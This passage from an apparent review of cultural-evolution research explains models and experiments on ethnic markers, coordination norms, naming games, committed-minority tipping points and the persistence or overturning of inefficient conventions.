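Markers can persist without separate territories. In a run with the same starting shares and migration as before, but with *e* and *r* both zero, clothing quickly became a reliable guide to behaviour. People with the less common behaviour then met only each other, so they no longer lost anything by being a minority. Migration mixed the groups until they were identical, but both kinds of people remained, each with its own norm and clothing. This arrangement is permanent only if *e* and *r* are very small. If they are somewhat larger, it can last a long time before one kind takes over.

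The equations leave out chance, which matters in small groups. Rollins (2010) simulated the same model with individual people in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*, and needed at least 1,000 per group to reproduce the results accurately. Even in a group of that size, with the starting shares above, chance alone would typically create a covariance of about 0.006, about 25 times the first contribution from migration. Chance might therefore have largely determined which marker went with which norm in a real society. It could perhaps also start the process without migration, which the paper treats as essential.

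### Why people would come to care about markers

So far *e* and *r* have been fixed, but McElreath and colleagues argue that natural selection should lower both. In the equal mixture above, a person who meets others at random finds a match half the time. Someone who always meets people in the same colour finds one about 70% of the time on average. The figure is 82% for people with typical clothes, who make up 82% of the mixture, and 18% for the rest. Someone who copies clothes and behaviour from the same person has an 82% chance of getting a typical combination, compared with 50% for someone who copies each from a different person.

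So people do better if they prefer partners with their own marker and learn norms and markers together. Selection might not bring *e* and *r* to zero, since people have other reasons for choosing whom to meet and whom to copy. The advantage also depends on clothing being informative about norms. Deep inside a region with only one custom, being choosy has hardly any benefit.

The model gives two predictions about psychology. Members of marked communities should prefer to deal with people marked like themselves, at least when they need to coordinate. They should also acquire at least some norms and markers together, and keep those combinations for much of their lives. McElreath and colleagues say that the process they describe is unlikely to work if the second prediction is false.

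Neither prediction requires people to dislike other groups or want to be different from them. *The cultural evolution of distortion in music* (2025) describes a model in which people benefit from differing from the other group. Without that benefit, people in the model always end up alike if the same version of a trait works best for everyone. In the 2003 model, groups can stay different just because their members mostly interact within their own group.

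McElreath and colleagues also make three predictions about where markers should appear:

- Ethnic differences should be stronger near a boundary than deep within a group's territory. They mention some suggestive data from around Lake Baringo in Kenya but consider them inadequate as a test.
- The boundaries of norms and markers should coincide, while other parts of culture may have quite different boundaries.
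- The traits that differed most when two groups first met should be the first to become markers. To test this, one could look at migrants from two isolated populations who now live side by side, using the populations they left as evidence of the original differences.

The second prediction is about norms for which several solutions work as long as people agree on one, such as who does which household tasks. A useful tool could spread across an ethnic boundary without contradicting the model, because a better plough works whatever the neighbours use.

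### Inefficient norms can be marked too

In the basic model the two behaviours are equally good. McElreath and colleagues also tried games like the A/B game, in which one behaviour has a higher payoff when people match but a lower one when they don't. Marked groups with different behaviours regularly appeared even when the payoffs were far from equal. If most of a group chooses B, someone who tries A does worse, so B spreads, along with whatever clothing goes with it. The fact that a norm has a marker therefore isn't evidence that the norm is good for the people who follow it.

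However, markers can also help a better norm to spread. Suppose that everyone who chooses A wears red, everyone who chooses B wears blue, and the two kinds live in the same group. If *e* is 0.3 and a fifth of the group choose A, the A-choosers earn 3.04 on average and the B-choosers earn 2.94. At this value of *e*, A's threshold falls from 60% to about 13%, and it disappears once *e* is one quarter or less. A-choosers gain the same advantage that people gained earlier by moving to a town of A-choosers, but here they can find each other without moving. The advantage depends on clothing reliably showing which norm a person follows, so a lot of recombination would remove it.

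Markers may also matter less if people learn in a different way. Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2020), in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, modelled people who had fixed markers and learned only from their own results. Each person had an aspiration level, and became more likely to repeat a choice if its payoff was above that level and less likely if it was below. With payoffs of 1.5 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, people learned to match nearly every time if their aspiration was between 1 and 1.25. At 1 or below, every outcome satisfied them, and above 1.25, most changes came from disappointment, so in both cases they matched only about half the time.

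When one behaviour paid more than the other, everyone in Ozaita and colleagues' example chose it, whatever their partner's marker. They conclude that markers become irrelevant unless the conventions are equally good. But the example isn't a hard test of the 2003 result. Its payoffs put the threshold for the better behaviour at exactly one half, so people did not have to overcome a disadvantage like A's in the A/B game. People also started with random choices in a single population, whereas the 2003 model often starts with different majorities in different groups.

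McElreath and colleagues expect norms of cooperation to acquire markers as well, because punishment can turn a cooperation problem into a coordination game. They stress that the cooperation depends on the punishment, not on the markers. In the earlier example, however, a defector facing a fine of 3 would gain by dressing as a cooperator, because it earns 2 from meeting a cooperator but only 1 from meeting another defector. Only a fine above 4 would remove this reason for disguise.

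### The 1987 model: whom to learn from

Boyd and Richerson published an earlier model of ethnic markers in 1987. As Bunce and McElreath explain, it dealt with adaptations to the environment, while the 2003 model deals with norms. Suppose the best time to plant is early in a valley and late in the hills above it. A hill farmer who copies a visitor from the valley will lose part of the crop. If the two groups dress differently, the farmer can avoid this mistake by learning from people in local dress. As in the later model, migration links clothing to behaviour, and people's preference for others with their own marker then protects useful local customs from mixing.

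Efferson and Lalive describe both models as dealing with the problem of telling valuable local information from misleading exotic information. But the models differ in what makes a custom worth following. In the hills, planting late is better even for a farmer whose neighbours all plant early. In the 2003 model, a behaviour is better only because most people nearby follow it, and the group would do just as well if everyone switched. So a custom that survived by the 1987 process probably suits, or once suited, the place where people follow it, while one that survived by the 2003 process may have no advantage other than being common.

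Bunce and McElreath point out a shortcoming of both models: people from different groups meet only because the model requires it, and never gain anything they couldn't get at home. In reality, people nearly always choose to have some dealings with other groups, for trade or work for example, and may even adopt some of their norms. If these dealings are valuable enough, someone who avoids strangers with a different marker will be worse off. It might then be better to learn how to deal with each group than to meet only one's own.

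### Markers and unequal shares

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000), people meet at random but can treat a partner differently depending on the partner's marker, or "tag", which is light or dark and never changes. Each partner demands 30%, 50% or 70% of some property. If their demands add up to no more than 100%, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. People learn much as in adaptive play, except that each person remembers only their own past partners and keeps a separate memory for each tag.

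Without tags, equal shares are the only possible convention. A 70–30 split is also an equilibrium between two people, but strangers who look alike can't tell which of them should take the larger share. Populations without tags sometimes got stuck in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, where everyone demanded either 70% or 30% and many pairs failed to agree or left property unclaimed. People then received about a quarter of the property on average, half as much as under equal sharing. In one run the fractious state lasted more than a billion periods.

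Tags make a 70–30 convention possible because people can use them to tell who takes which share. Axtell and colleagues ran the model with 50 people of each tag, dark and light. Each person remembered 20 meetings and made random demands 20% of the time. In one run, after 225 periods, people shared equally with others of their own tag, but darks demanded 70% from lights and lights accepted 30%. The tags were unrelated to ability, and chance alone had decided which group came out ahead. In another run, darks again dominated lights and shared equally among themselves, while lights were in a fractious state with one another.

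Equal shares have the advantage in the very long run. If a dark player remembers 20 meetings with lights, and the light demanded half in six of them, the dark player does better by demanding half too. Under equal sharing, a player would have to remember eight meetings with people who demanded 70% before giving in was even as good as demanding half. But everyone has a separate memory, so a change of convention requires many people to have unusual experiences at about the same time. Even with only ten people of each tag and a memory of ten meetings, the move from a class system to equal sharing was too rare for Axtell and colleagues to study systematically.

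McElreath and colleagues say that this model works for similar reasons to theirs. In both, a marker that began with no meaning acquires one because people's experiences come to depend on it. But the argument that nobody gains by misleading others does not apply to this model. A light who could pass as dark would get 50% instead of 30% from darks, and 70% instead of 50% from lights. If people could change their tags as easily as their clothes, lights would have good reason to become dark, and once they all had, only the darks' custom of sharing equally with each other would remain.

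## Tests of the marker model in experiments and in the field

In the 2003 model, two groups start with slightly different customs and end up with differences in clothing that strangers can use to predict each other's behavior. To test whether real people would develop such markers, Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, had laboratory participants play a coordination game and choose between two shapes that initially had no meaning.

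### Triangles and circles

Efferson and colleagues formed populations of ten and divided each into two groups of five. Players chose A or B, and earned 1 point if their partner had chosen differently. In one group, players earned 41 points for matching on A and 21 for matching on B. In the other group, these two payoffs were reversed. Nobody told the players which group they were in.

Each of the 80 periods went as follows:

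1. Players chose A or B, and also a triangle or a circle.
2. One random player from each group swapped places. Everyone knew this would happen, but not who had moved.
3. Players asked either for a partner with their own shape or for anyone in their group.
4. Players met their partners and earned their points.

In a talk on what appears to be the same experiment, Efferson and Lalive add that before choosing, players could see the last behaviour, shape and earnings of one other member of their group. They analysed 9,600 choices over 80 periods, which implies 120 players.

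In a control version, the computer gave everyone a random shape after the swap, so shapes could never predict behaviour. About half the players there asked for a partner with their own shape, which suggests they didn't care which shape their partner had. When players kept the shapes they had chosen, shapes predicted behaviour no better than in the control during the first five periods, but much better during the last five. By then 87% of players were asking for a partner with their own shape. This supports the model's prediction that people who need to coordinate will prefer partners with their own marker.

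The model also predicts that people acquire norms and markers together, but the evidence only partly supports this. Players tended either to keep both their behaviour and their shape or to change both. This tendency was strongest after they had earned 41 points, when they nearly always kept both. So people hold on to a combination that has worked, but this is weaker evidence that they copy whole combinations from someone successful, as the model assumes.

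Players earned an average of 27.5 points a period, compared with 20.8 in the control. Perfectly reliable shapes would have raised the average only to 33, because a player who had just moved would have had nobody to match. If all ten players had agreed on A and ignored the shapes, they would have earned 41 points in one group and 21 in the other, or 31 on average. Marked norms could therefore have earned players at most 2 points a period more than a single shared norm.

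To check whether players simply liked others with their own shape, Efferson and colleagues ran a second experiment in which players lost 1 point if they got a partner with the same shape.

| Version | Did shapes come to predict behaviour? | Players asking for their own shape in later periods |
|---|---|---|
| Players choose a shape every period | Yes | 55–60% |
| Players choose a shape once and keep it | No | 15–25% |
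| A and B both pay 21 in both groups | No, since everyone ended up choosing A | 15–25% |

Most players lost interest in uninformative shapes, though a few may have liked their own shape anyway. The middle row also suggests that a marker people can't change is a poor guide to their norms when people move between groups and adapt.

No marked groups formed in the version with equal payoffs, which is in one way the closest to the 2003 model, where the two norms are equally good everywhere. This is only weak evidence against the model, because in groups of five, chance can easily give both groups the same majority. In the versions where markers worked, each group had its own best behaviour, more like the hills and the valley in the 1987 model. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that markers form once something keeps two groups different than to the claim that imitation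 alone can keep them different.

In 2022 Ozaita and colleagues reported an experiment with 360 people in which markers made hardly any difference. Each person received a permanent blue or yellow hat. Over 75 rounds, they gained a point for choosing the same action as their partner and lost half a point for choosing a different one. In some groups, three-quarters of a person's partners wore the same colour. Nearly every group still settled on a single action. Sometimes people with different colours began with different habits, but one action later took over. When participants then had to estimate the number of dots in a picture, they gave no more weight to answers from people with their own colour than to answers from the others.

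Ozaita and colleagues left out migration, so they tested whether arbitrary markers can split a single group in two. The 2003 model gives little reason to expect such a split, since its markers first become meaningful when groups with different customs mix.

Participants in both experiments had only one visible trait, so neither could test the prediction that the trait that differs most when two groups first meet will become a marker first. A version with colours as well as shapes could test this if the two groups started out differing more in one than in the other.

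### Are markers clearest where groups meet?

The Masikoro, Mikea and Vezo of south-western Madagascar think of themselves as farmers, forest foragers and fishers, though many do each other's work. They trade, intermarry and hold rituals together. In *Ethnic Markers without Ethnic Conflict*, Tucker, Ringen and colleagues (2021) asked 355 adults in six villages to judge photographs of strangers from villages at least 65 km away. In three of the four experiments, the judges sorted the photographs by ethnic group.

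| People in the photographs | Groups to choose from | Correct by guessing | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In everyday clothes | 3 | 33% | 65% |
| Posing as members of their group | 3 | 33% | 80% |
| At the market | 2 | 50% | 59% |

People's clothes, hair and posture show their group, but less clearly at the market, the main place where the groups meet. Judges closed nearly half the gap between guessing and a perfect score with everyday clothes, but less than a fifth with market clothes, so the number of options doesn't explain the difference. All three estimates are uncertain, though, and the plausible range for the market runs from 41% to 76%. For some of the market photographs, judges also had to tell Mikea from Masikoro, which they found hard in the other experiments too.

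Tucker and colleagues suspect that many Mikea dress like Masikoro on market day. Mikea told the researchers that Masikoro traders try to trick them, and that they save their best clothes for the market so that they can pass as Masikoro. In the 2003 model, nobody gains by wearing a misleading marker, but a buyer does gain if it gets them a better price. Accents can mislead too, and *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* reports that some groups are better than others at noticing fakes. This ability would be of little use if people used markers only to coordinate.

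The market result counts against the prediction that ethnic differences are strongest near a boundary, but not decisively. The prediction is about the places where people live, not what they wear for a day at the market. Buyers and sellers throughout Madagascar also follow the same routine, so they can trade without knowing which group the other person belongs to. When they measure out maize, for instance, each puts one grain in their mouth for every ten measures to keep count.

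Evidence from southern India also counts against the model, though less strongly. Tamil women draw looping patterns called *kolams* on their thresholds each morning in rice powder or chalk. *Limited Scope for Group Coordination in Stylistic Variations of Kolam Art* (Tran, Kucharský and colleagues, 2021) broke down 3,139 drawings by 192 women into sequences of strokes. Caste accounted for only 3% to 12% of the variation, depending on the kind of stroke, while differences between individual artists accounted for 60% to 83%.

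Tran and colleagues think this contradicts the model, which predicts clear markers along cultural boundaries. But the model doesn't imply that every visible trait becomes a marker. A woman's clothes, her name and the mark on her forehead can already indicate her caste, and the neighbours who see her threshold usually know her. The households were also all within about 3 km of each other, so Tran and colleagues couldn't compare drawings near a boundary with drawings far from one. So far there is one result against the prediction and no good evidence for it. A proper test would compare the same group's markers in mixed villages and in villages where only that group lives.

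### Markers without different norms

The model also predicts that norms and markers have the same boundaries, and evidence from East Africa supports this. Tucker and colleagues report that Handley and Mathew studied four herding peoples there and found that culture differed more between ethnic groups than between the subdivisions within them.

In Madagascar, Tucker and colleagues found little sign of this. They asked people about their beliefs and practices and calculated how much of the variation in the answers was between groups. For food taboos, about 7% was between ethnic groups and 5% between villages, a difference too small to be sure of. For supernatural beliefs, both figures were about 6%.

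In the 2003 simulations, groups' markers never stayed different unless their norms also differed, so the Malagasy groups are a difficult case for the model. Their markers may be left over from the seventeenth century. According to local tradition, the ancestors of the Masikoro paid tribute to the kings, those of the Mikea hid in the forest, and those of the Vezo sailed away. But if groups exchange even 1% of their members a year, mixing removes almost all of any difference between them in three centuries.

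Work may help to maintain the markers. Salt water bleaches the hair of Vezo men who swim, and the flannel sheets that Masikoro herders wear keep them warm at dusk. Work can't be the whole explanation, because Vezo men also bleach their hair with chemicals, which doesn't help them fish. The markers are also a weaker guide to useful skills than they would be in the 1987 model. Knowledge of farming, foraging and fishing varied more with the kind of place where someone grew up (11% of the variation) than with their ethnic group (7%).

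In their fourth experiment, Tucker and colleagues asked judges to pick five people from the photographs for a work team far from home. The team that cooperated best would get double pay. Judges were about as likely to reject members of their own group as to choose them. Only four of the 90 judges mentioned ethnicity as a reason for trusting someone, and three of those four preferred a person from another group. This result is compatible with the laboratory finding about shapes if the three groups share most of their norms, because the model gives a reason to prefer partners from one's own group only when they are easier to coordinate with.

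Robert Boyd, who helped develop the 2003 model, has argued that ethnicity has no single explanation. In southern Peru, Quechua and Aymara speakers live in the same villages, and the division between the languages doesn't match economic, political or religious differences. Cristina Moya and Boyd concluded in 2015 that markers, stereotypes and the belief that a group has an inborn essence may have evolved for different reasons, and needn't all apply to the same groups. If they are right, some markers follow coordination norms and others don't. This fits the mixed evidence well, but it makes the 2003 model harder to test, because a marker that doesn't follow a norm may be of a different kind rather than evidence against the model.

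### When it pays to deal with outsiders

Masikoro would get very little fish if they avoided the other groups, which is the best policy in the 2003 model. In *Sustainability of minority culture when inter-ethnic interaction is profitable*, Bunce and McElreath (2018) consider what happens to a minority's norms when its members benefit from dealing with the majority. According to Tucker and colleagues, Bunce and McElreath predict that the group with less bargaining power adopts the other group's norms for dealings between the two.

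Suppose a worker and an employer from different groups must follow the same norm to work together, and adopting the other's norm would lower either one's payoff by 2. If they fail to agree, the worker loses 10, but the employer loses only 1 because it is easy to hire someone else. The worker is then better off adapting, but the employer isn't, even if the two norms are equally good. The norm that spreads may therefore simply be that of the group that loses less when the two sides fail to agree.

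Bunce and McElreath's 2017 field study took place in the Peruvian Amazon among the Matsigenka, an indigenous people, and the Colonos, who are settlers. Matsigenka who had gone to school with Colonos were more likely to hold norms typical of Colonos. Even extensive experience of trade or wage labour with Colonos had a weaker association with holding these norms. Bunce and McElreath think several mechanisms may contribute but consider bargaining power especially important. A pupil at a Colono boarding school, for example, has little power to negotiate with the teachers about whose norms to follow.

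Families who send their children to these schools may already have had different norms. *Matsigenka and Colonos*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, describes a longer study that follows both communities over time, along with boarding-school pupils and their teachers. This should help to separate the schools' effect on norms from those earlier differences.

People can also learn both sets of norms, and Bunce (2021) found in interviews at an Amazonian ethnic boundary that this was common. They can still use markers, but to decide how to behave towards someone rather than whom to avoid. However, once everyone in a minority knows the majority's norms, they no longer need their own to coordinate with each other. Bunce's mathematical model suggests that a minority can still keep its norms if its members place a high value on their group identity. Coordination alone would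 not explain why the norms survive in that case.

### Signals that only insiders notice

An open marker lets similar people recognize each other, but it also shows everyone else that they are different. In *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*, Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018) model an alternative, a signal that similar people understand and others don't notice. A joke that depends on shared knowledge can work this way.

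Suppose 20% of people are similar to the person sending the signal. An open signal reaches 80% of everyone, while a joke reaches 40% of the similar people and nobody else. If people stay neutral towards anyone they know nothing about, 64% will dislike the open signaller and nobody will dislike the joker. If they instead dislike everyone who hasn't shown that they are similar, 84% will dislike the open signaller and 92% will dislike the joker, because the joke reaches fewer of the similar people.

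Being disliked matters most when people can't choose their partners, as when a teacher pairs two students for a project. Open signals are better when people can choose freely, because they help similar people find each other. Smaldino and colleagues conclude that covert signals do best when people often have to work with whoever is available, similar people are rare and being disliked does serious harm. They expect to find open markers between ethnic groups and covert signals within them, so their argument limits where the 2003 model applies but doesn't contradict it.

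Tran and colleagues suggest that kolams may reveal so little about caste because people from different castes often have to work together on farms. That seems doubtful, since the clothes and names of the women who draw kolams can reveal their caste anyway.

A more direct test used political messages. In *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (2022), participants shared tweets from their own political side, and chose a higher proportion of covert ones when the audience included more people from the other side. The theory predicts this, but participants' rewards depended on how the audience perceived them, so they may only have been trying to earn more. The results also suggested that signals vary in how covert they are, but in the model each signal is either open or covert.

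## Laboratory groups that form and overturn conventions

The marker experiments gave players a reason to prefer A or B. Other experiments start with equally good options, so that researchers can watch a convention form and then try to overturn it. In several, people try to agree on a name, since any name works if everyone uses it.

### The naming game

Luc Steels designed the naming game to test whether a language could organise itself without anyone setting its rules. According to *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods*, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues reduced it to a minimal version in 2006. Each simulated player keeps a list of names for one object, which is empty at the start. Each step goes as follows:

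1. Chance picks a speaker and a hearer.
2. The speaker says a name from their list, or makes one up if the list is empty.
3. If the name is already on the hearer's list, both players delete every other name. If not, the hearer adds it.

Suppose the speaker's list has Mary and Emily on it, and the hearer's has Emily and Sophie. If the speaker says "Emily", both keep only Emily. If the speaker says "Mary", the hearer adds it and has three names. Lists grow at first, then shrink as names overlap, and the game ends when everyone has the same single name. Nobody needs to know which name is most popular. The first large experiments used people, and language models have since played a version of the game.

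### One shared name or several local ones

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited players online and showed them a photograph of a face. Each player had 20 seconds to type a name for it while a partner did the same. If the names matched, each player gained 50 cents, and if not, each lost 25 cents, though nobody could go into debt. Players then saw their partner's answer and named the same face again with another partner. They didn't know how many others were in the game, and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

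The groups differed in who could play with whom. In some, people formed a ring and each person played only with the two nearest people on either side. In others, each person had four randomly chosen partners, and in still others, anyone could play with anyone.

In groups of 24, which played about 25 rounds, the rings did better at first, and some had a success rate of 50% by the fourth round. But different stretches of the ring settled on different names, and people at the borders between them kept failing to match, so success rates stayed below 75%. The random networks got stuck in much the same way. In the fully mixed groups, where anyone could meet anyone, players failed more often at first, but one name passed 60% by round 12 and everyone was using it by round 22. Groups of 48 showed the same contrast over about 30 rounds, and a single group of 96 also reached a shared name in a game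 of 40 rounds. On average, the most popular name reached 30% of the players in the rings, 33% in the random networks and 96% in the fully mixed groups.

Two people who meet repeatedly can do well with a name that nobody else uses, but that doesn't work for people who keep meeting strangers, so they drop names that only a few others know.

Ellison found that conventions change faster on a ring than in a mixed population, which may seem to conflict with this result. Centola and Baronchelli point out that such work deals with two options, one of which has a higher payoff. A small cluster can spread a better option along a ring, but a cluster with an equally good name has no advantage at its borders. Groups on the rings might also have agreed eventually if they had played more than 25 rounds.

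Priniski, Linford and colleagues (2026), in *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions*, repeated the face-naming game in a preregistered experiment with groups of 20 and 50. They ran 40 rounds, with three groups for each combination of size and network type. The fully mixed groups again converged much faster than the rings, even though only the highest scorer received a bonus.

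Other groups in the same study read about the Fukushima nuclear disaster and tried to match hashtags for it. Mixed groups still agreed faster than rings, but by a smaller margin, and they were slower than the mixed groups that named faces. People kept trying new hashtags for longer, probably because they had views about which ones described the disaster well. The most successful name, Emily, matched 65% of the time it was used, and the most successful hashtag, #Nuclear, matched about 40% of the time. A simulated naming game predicted faster agreement than people achieved, because its players have no opinions about the options.

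People may not carry a convention over to a new partner. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026), pairs played a colour-matching game and developed arbitrary rankings of the colours. When an experienced player joined a newcomer, the new pair formed a convention faster, but it wasn't the ranking the experienced player had used before.

### Can a quarter of a group overturn its convention?

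A committed minority is a set of people who keep to an alternative whatever the others do. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) added such minorities to ten fully mixed groups of 20 to 30 people. Each group first played the naming game until it had a convention. Confederates of the researchers then entered a different name for the rest of the game.

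The ten groups were paired so that one group in each pair had a minority below 25% and the other had one of 25% to 31%. Most of the other players adopted the new name in all five groups with the larger minorities, but in none of the other five. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair, the successful minority had just one more confederate than the one that failed. Where the minority failed, only 6% of the other players on average were using the new name in the final round, and those who had tried it earlier generally went back to the old one.

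The threshold is one half when two names are equally good. A minority of 25% was enough because people respond to the few plays they have recently seen, as in Young's adaptive play. Centola and colleagues could predict 80% of choices by assuming that people remembered roughly the last 12 plays and chose the best reply to them.

A simple calculation shows how this works in a large, mixed population. Let *c* be the committed share and *x* the present share using the new name. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that the new name is in the majority among 12 remembered plays, with a coin toss deciding ties. The next share is then

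*c* + (1 − *c*)*F*(*x*).

If *c* is 20%, about 1% of the others see enough of the new name to try it, and its share settles at 21%. If *c* is 25%, about 3% of the others try it at first, which raises its share to nearly 28%. Then 5% of the others try it, and the share keeps growing until nearly everyone has switched. The dividing line is about 24%, close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues got from simulations of large populations.

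The same method shows how much the critical share depends on memory and payoffs. The last two rows use the A/B game from the money example, where A is better for everyone but has a threshold of 60%.

| Change of convention | Plays remembered | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Between equally good names | 3 | 11% |
| Between equally good names | 12 | 24% |
| Between equally good names | 100 | 39% |
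| From A to B | 12 | 14% |
| From B to A | 12 | 38% |

People with long memories are harder to convert because a chance run of meetings with the minority influences them less. A minority that wants to replace the better convention with the worse one can succeed at a much smaller size than one that wants the reverse.

The 25% threshold is a result for one kind of game, and Centola and colleagues say they don't expect it to be universal. Even in their setting, the threshold fell anywhere between 20% and 30% in simulations as short as the experiment. Earlier simulations of linguistic conventions had put it at 10%, but minorities of up to 21% failed in the experiment. Observers of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% or even 40%. The players also had no reason to become attached to a name, as people do to customs. When the researchers added a bias towards the old convention to their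 model, the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but they didn't test this on people.

The network also matters, as does whether the minority moves around in it. In a simulation by Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, ordinary agents follow the majority of what they have seen among their neighbours, while committed agents can swap places with the agents next to them. In many versions the minority eventually converted everyone, so the time this took was the more useful measure. Movement sped up the change more than any other factor.

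### A norm that nearly everyone has stopped wanting

The confederates' name was no better than the one it replaced. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) instead studied what happens when a convention becomes worse for nearly everyone who follows it. They ran the experiment with 1,020 students in 54 groups, 48 with 20 members and six with ten.

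In each round, players met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. In each round from the second on, each person who still preferred blue had a 10% chance of switching permanently to a preference for green. Everyone knew this, so they could work out that about half the group would prefer green by round 8, and 96% by round 31.

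An earlier draft, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017), gives the payoffs. In the basic version, a player earned 30 for choosing their preferred colour and 20 for the other. If two partners chose different colours, each lost 4 for every group member whose colour differed from their own. Suppose everyone now prefers green but still chooses blue, and so earns 20. The first person to switch to green loses 4 for each of the 19 others and gets 30 − 19 × 4 = −46. If everyone chose green, each would earn 30.

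To find the threshold, let *q* be the share of the others who choose green. Someone who prefers green and chooses it has a 1 − *q* chance of meeting a blue-chooser, and then loses 76(1 − *q*). They therefore expect 30 − 76(1 − *q*)² from green, and by the same reasoning 20 − 76*q*² from blue. The two are equal when *q* is about 43%. In general the threshold is

0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*,

where *b* is the extra payoff from the preferred colour (10 here) and *p* is the largest possible penalty (76). Raising the payoff from green to 50 lowers the threshold to 30%. Cutting the penalty from 4 per person to 1 lowers it to just under 24%, which Andreoni and colleagues round down to 23%.

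Some people will switch before the group reaches the threshold if they think they can speed up the change. In the model, a person who expects to bring it forward by γ rounds is willing to switch once the share of others who have switched reaches 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)*b*/*p*. For someone to go first, that share has to be zero or less. With a threshold of 43%, they would have to believe that switching would bring the change forward by at least 6.6 rounds, but with a threshold of 30%, 1.5 rounds would be enough. Under the distribution of γ that Andreoni and colleagues estimated, about one person in 200 would go first in the basic version, compared with more than half when the threshold is 30%. The model predicts that groups will almost always change if the threshold is below 35%, and that the probability of change drops quickly to zero above that.

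| Version | Threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher payoff from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

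In the basic version, the share choosing green never went above 20%, even when nearly everyone preferred it. Participants knew what the others wanted, but they held back because anyone who switched before the rest lost a lot.

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows (the 96% that the study reports). Half of these groups changed and half didn't, so guessing would have done much worse. Andreoni and colleagues estimated two of the model's quantities from the experiment, but the model also did well when they estimated those quantities from some versions of the experiment and predicted the others. The threshold alone doesn't explain the outcomes in the remaining 30 groups. All of them had a threshold of 43%, at which the basic groups never changed, yet 16 of the 30 changed. The model fits these results only if we assume that people became more optimistic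 about what their own switch would achieve.

### Penalties that players chose themselves

The fourth version is the most relevant to social norms, since people outside the laboratory also decide how harshly to treat someone who breaks a norm. Each player chose whether their partner would lose 1, 4 or 7 per dissenter if their colours differed. If everyone had chosen 1, the threshold would have been about 24% and the groups would probably have changed, but the penalties rose over time.

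In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers explain that players who still preferred blue set high penalties at first. Players who preferred green then did the same, to avoid the losses from a group split between two colours. People were also especially likely to raise the penalty after a mismatch had cost them a lot. So a person can want a norm to end and still help enforce it, and an outsider who saw only the penalties might well conclude that the group valued blue highly.

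### What helped groups to change

Increasing the reward for green or reducing the penalty for mismatches worked nearly every time. Both changes lower the threshold, much as a health campaign or greater tolerance of unusual behaviour might.

The opinion poll was almost as effective, although it didn't change any payoffs. In round 14, when about three-quarters of a group could be expected to prefer green, players said which colour they would like everyone to choose, and then saw the result. In the version with information about preferences, the instructions showed how many people in other groups had preferred each colour at each stage. Players could have calculated most of this themselves, but the poll and the instructions probably made each player more confident that the others were about to move, as Sweden's government needed to do with its citizens in 1967.

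Instant feedback did little to help, and it reduced the number of attempts to start a change. Anyone who tried green could see at once that almost nobody else had, whereas players in the other versions learned the group's totals one round late.

Rewarding the four people who had held out longest for the winning colour produced early switchers in every group, but only half the groups followed them. The reward did not encourage the more cautious people, who must also switch for the convention to change. In *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (2021), a commentary on the study, Efferson notes how unpredictable this version was.

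Across all versions, the people who tried green early tended to be more tolerant of risk and less fond of conforming. Most would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in groups that did change. Small groups changed more often than the basic ones, but took so long that they had the lowest average earnings of any version. Efferson concludes that moving to a better norm can leave people worse off overall if the transition is slow. Whether it does depends partly on how long people go on benefiting from the new norm, and the experiment stopped after 31 rounds.

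### When people don't know what others want

Sometimes a norm survives because people are wrong about how many others support it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. *'Everybody's doing it'* (Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy, 2020) compared this explanation with the view that a bad norm can last even when everyone knows what the others prefer, because it is an equilibrium. Preferences changed over time in the experiment, but players didn't know whether or how they were changing. Many seem to have believed, wrongly, that most of the group still liked the old norm. Smerdon and colleagues found clear support for the pluralistic ignorance explanation.

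The two experiments are compatible. Ignorance of what others think can keep a bad norm going, but Andreoni's basic groups kept theirs without it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change a norm. Publishing what people really think may be enough if they are mistaken about each other, but if they already know, they need a reason to expect that others will act on it. A poll could do both, which may be why polls look so promising, but this also makes it hard to tell from a successful poll what the problem was.

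### Groups that fail to reach the better outcome

A group can also end up with an outcome that none of its members preferred. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published experiments on the minimum-effort game. In groups of 14 to 16, each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Any number was an equilibrium if everyone chose it.

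Many players began with high numbers, but the lowest choice in each group soon fell to 1, and most of the other players lowered their choices too. Pairs who played together repeatedly usually reached 7. Group size explains much of this difference. If the others will each choose either 7 or 1, someone who chooses 7 gets $1.30 if everybody else does too, but only 10 cents if even one person chooses 1. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that *all* the others will choose it. In a pair, this means being 50% sure of one person. In a group of 16, it means being about 95.5% sure of each of the other 15, if they decide independently, and the thousand men in Lewis's millionaire example face the same problem.

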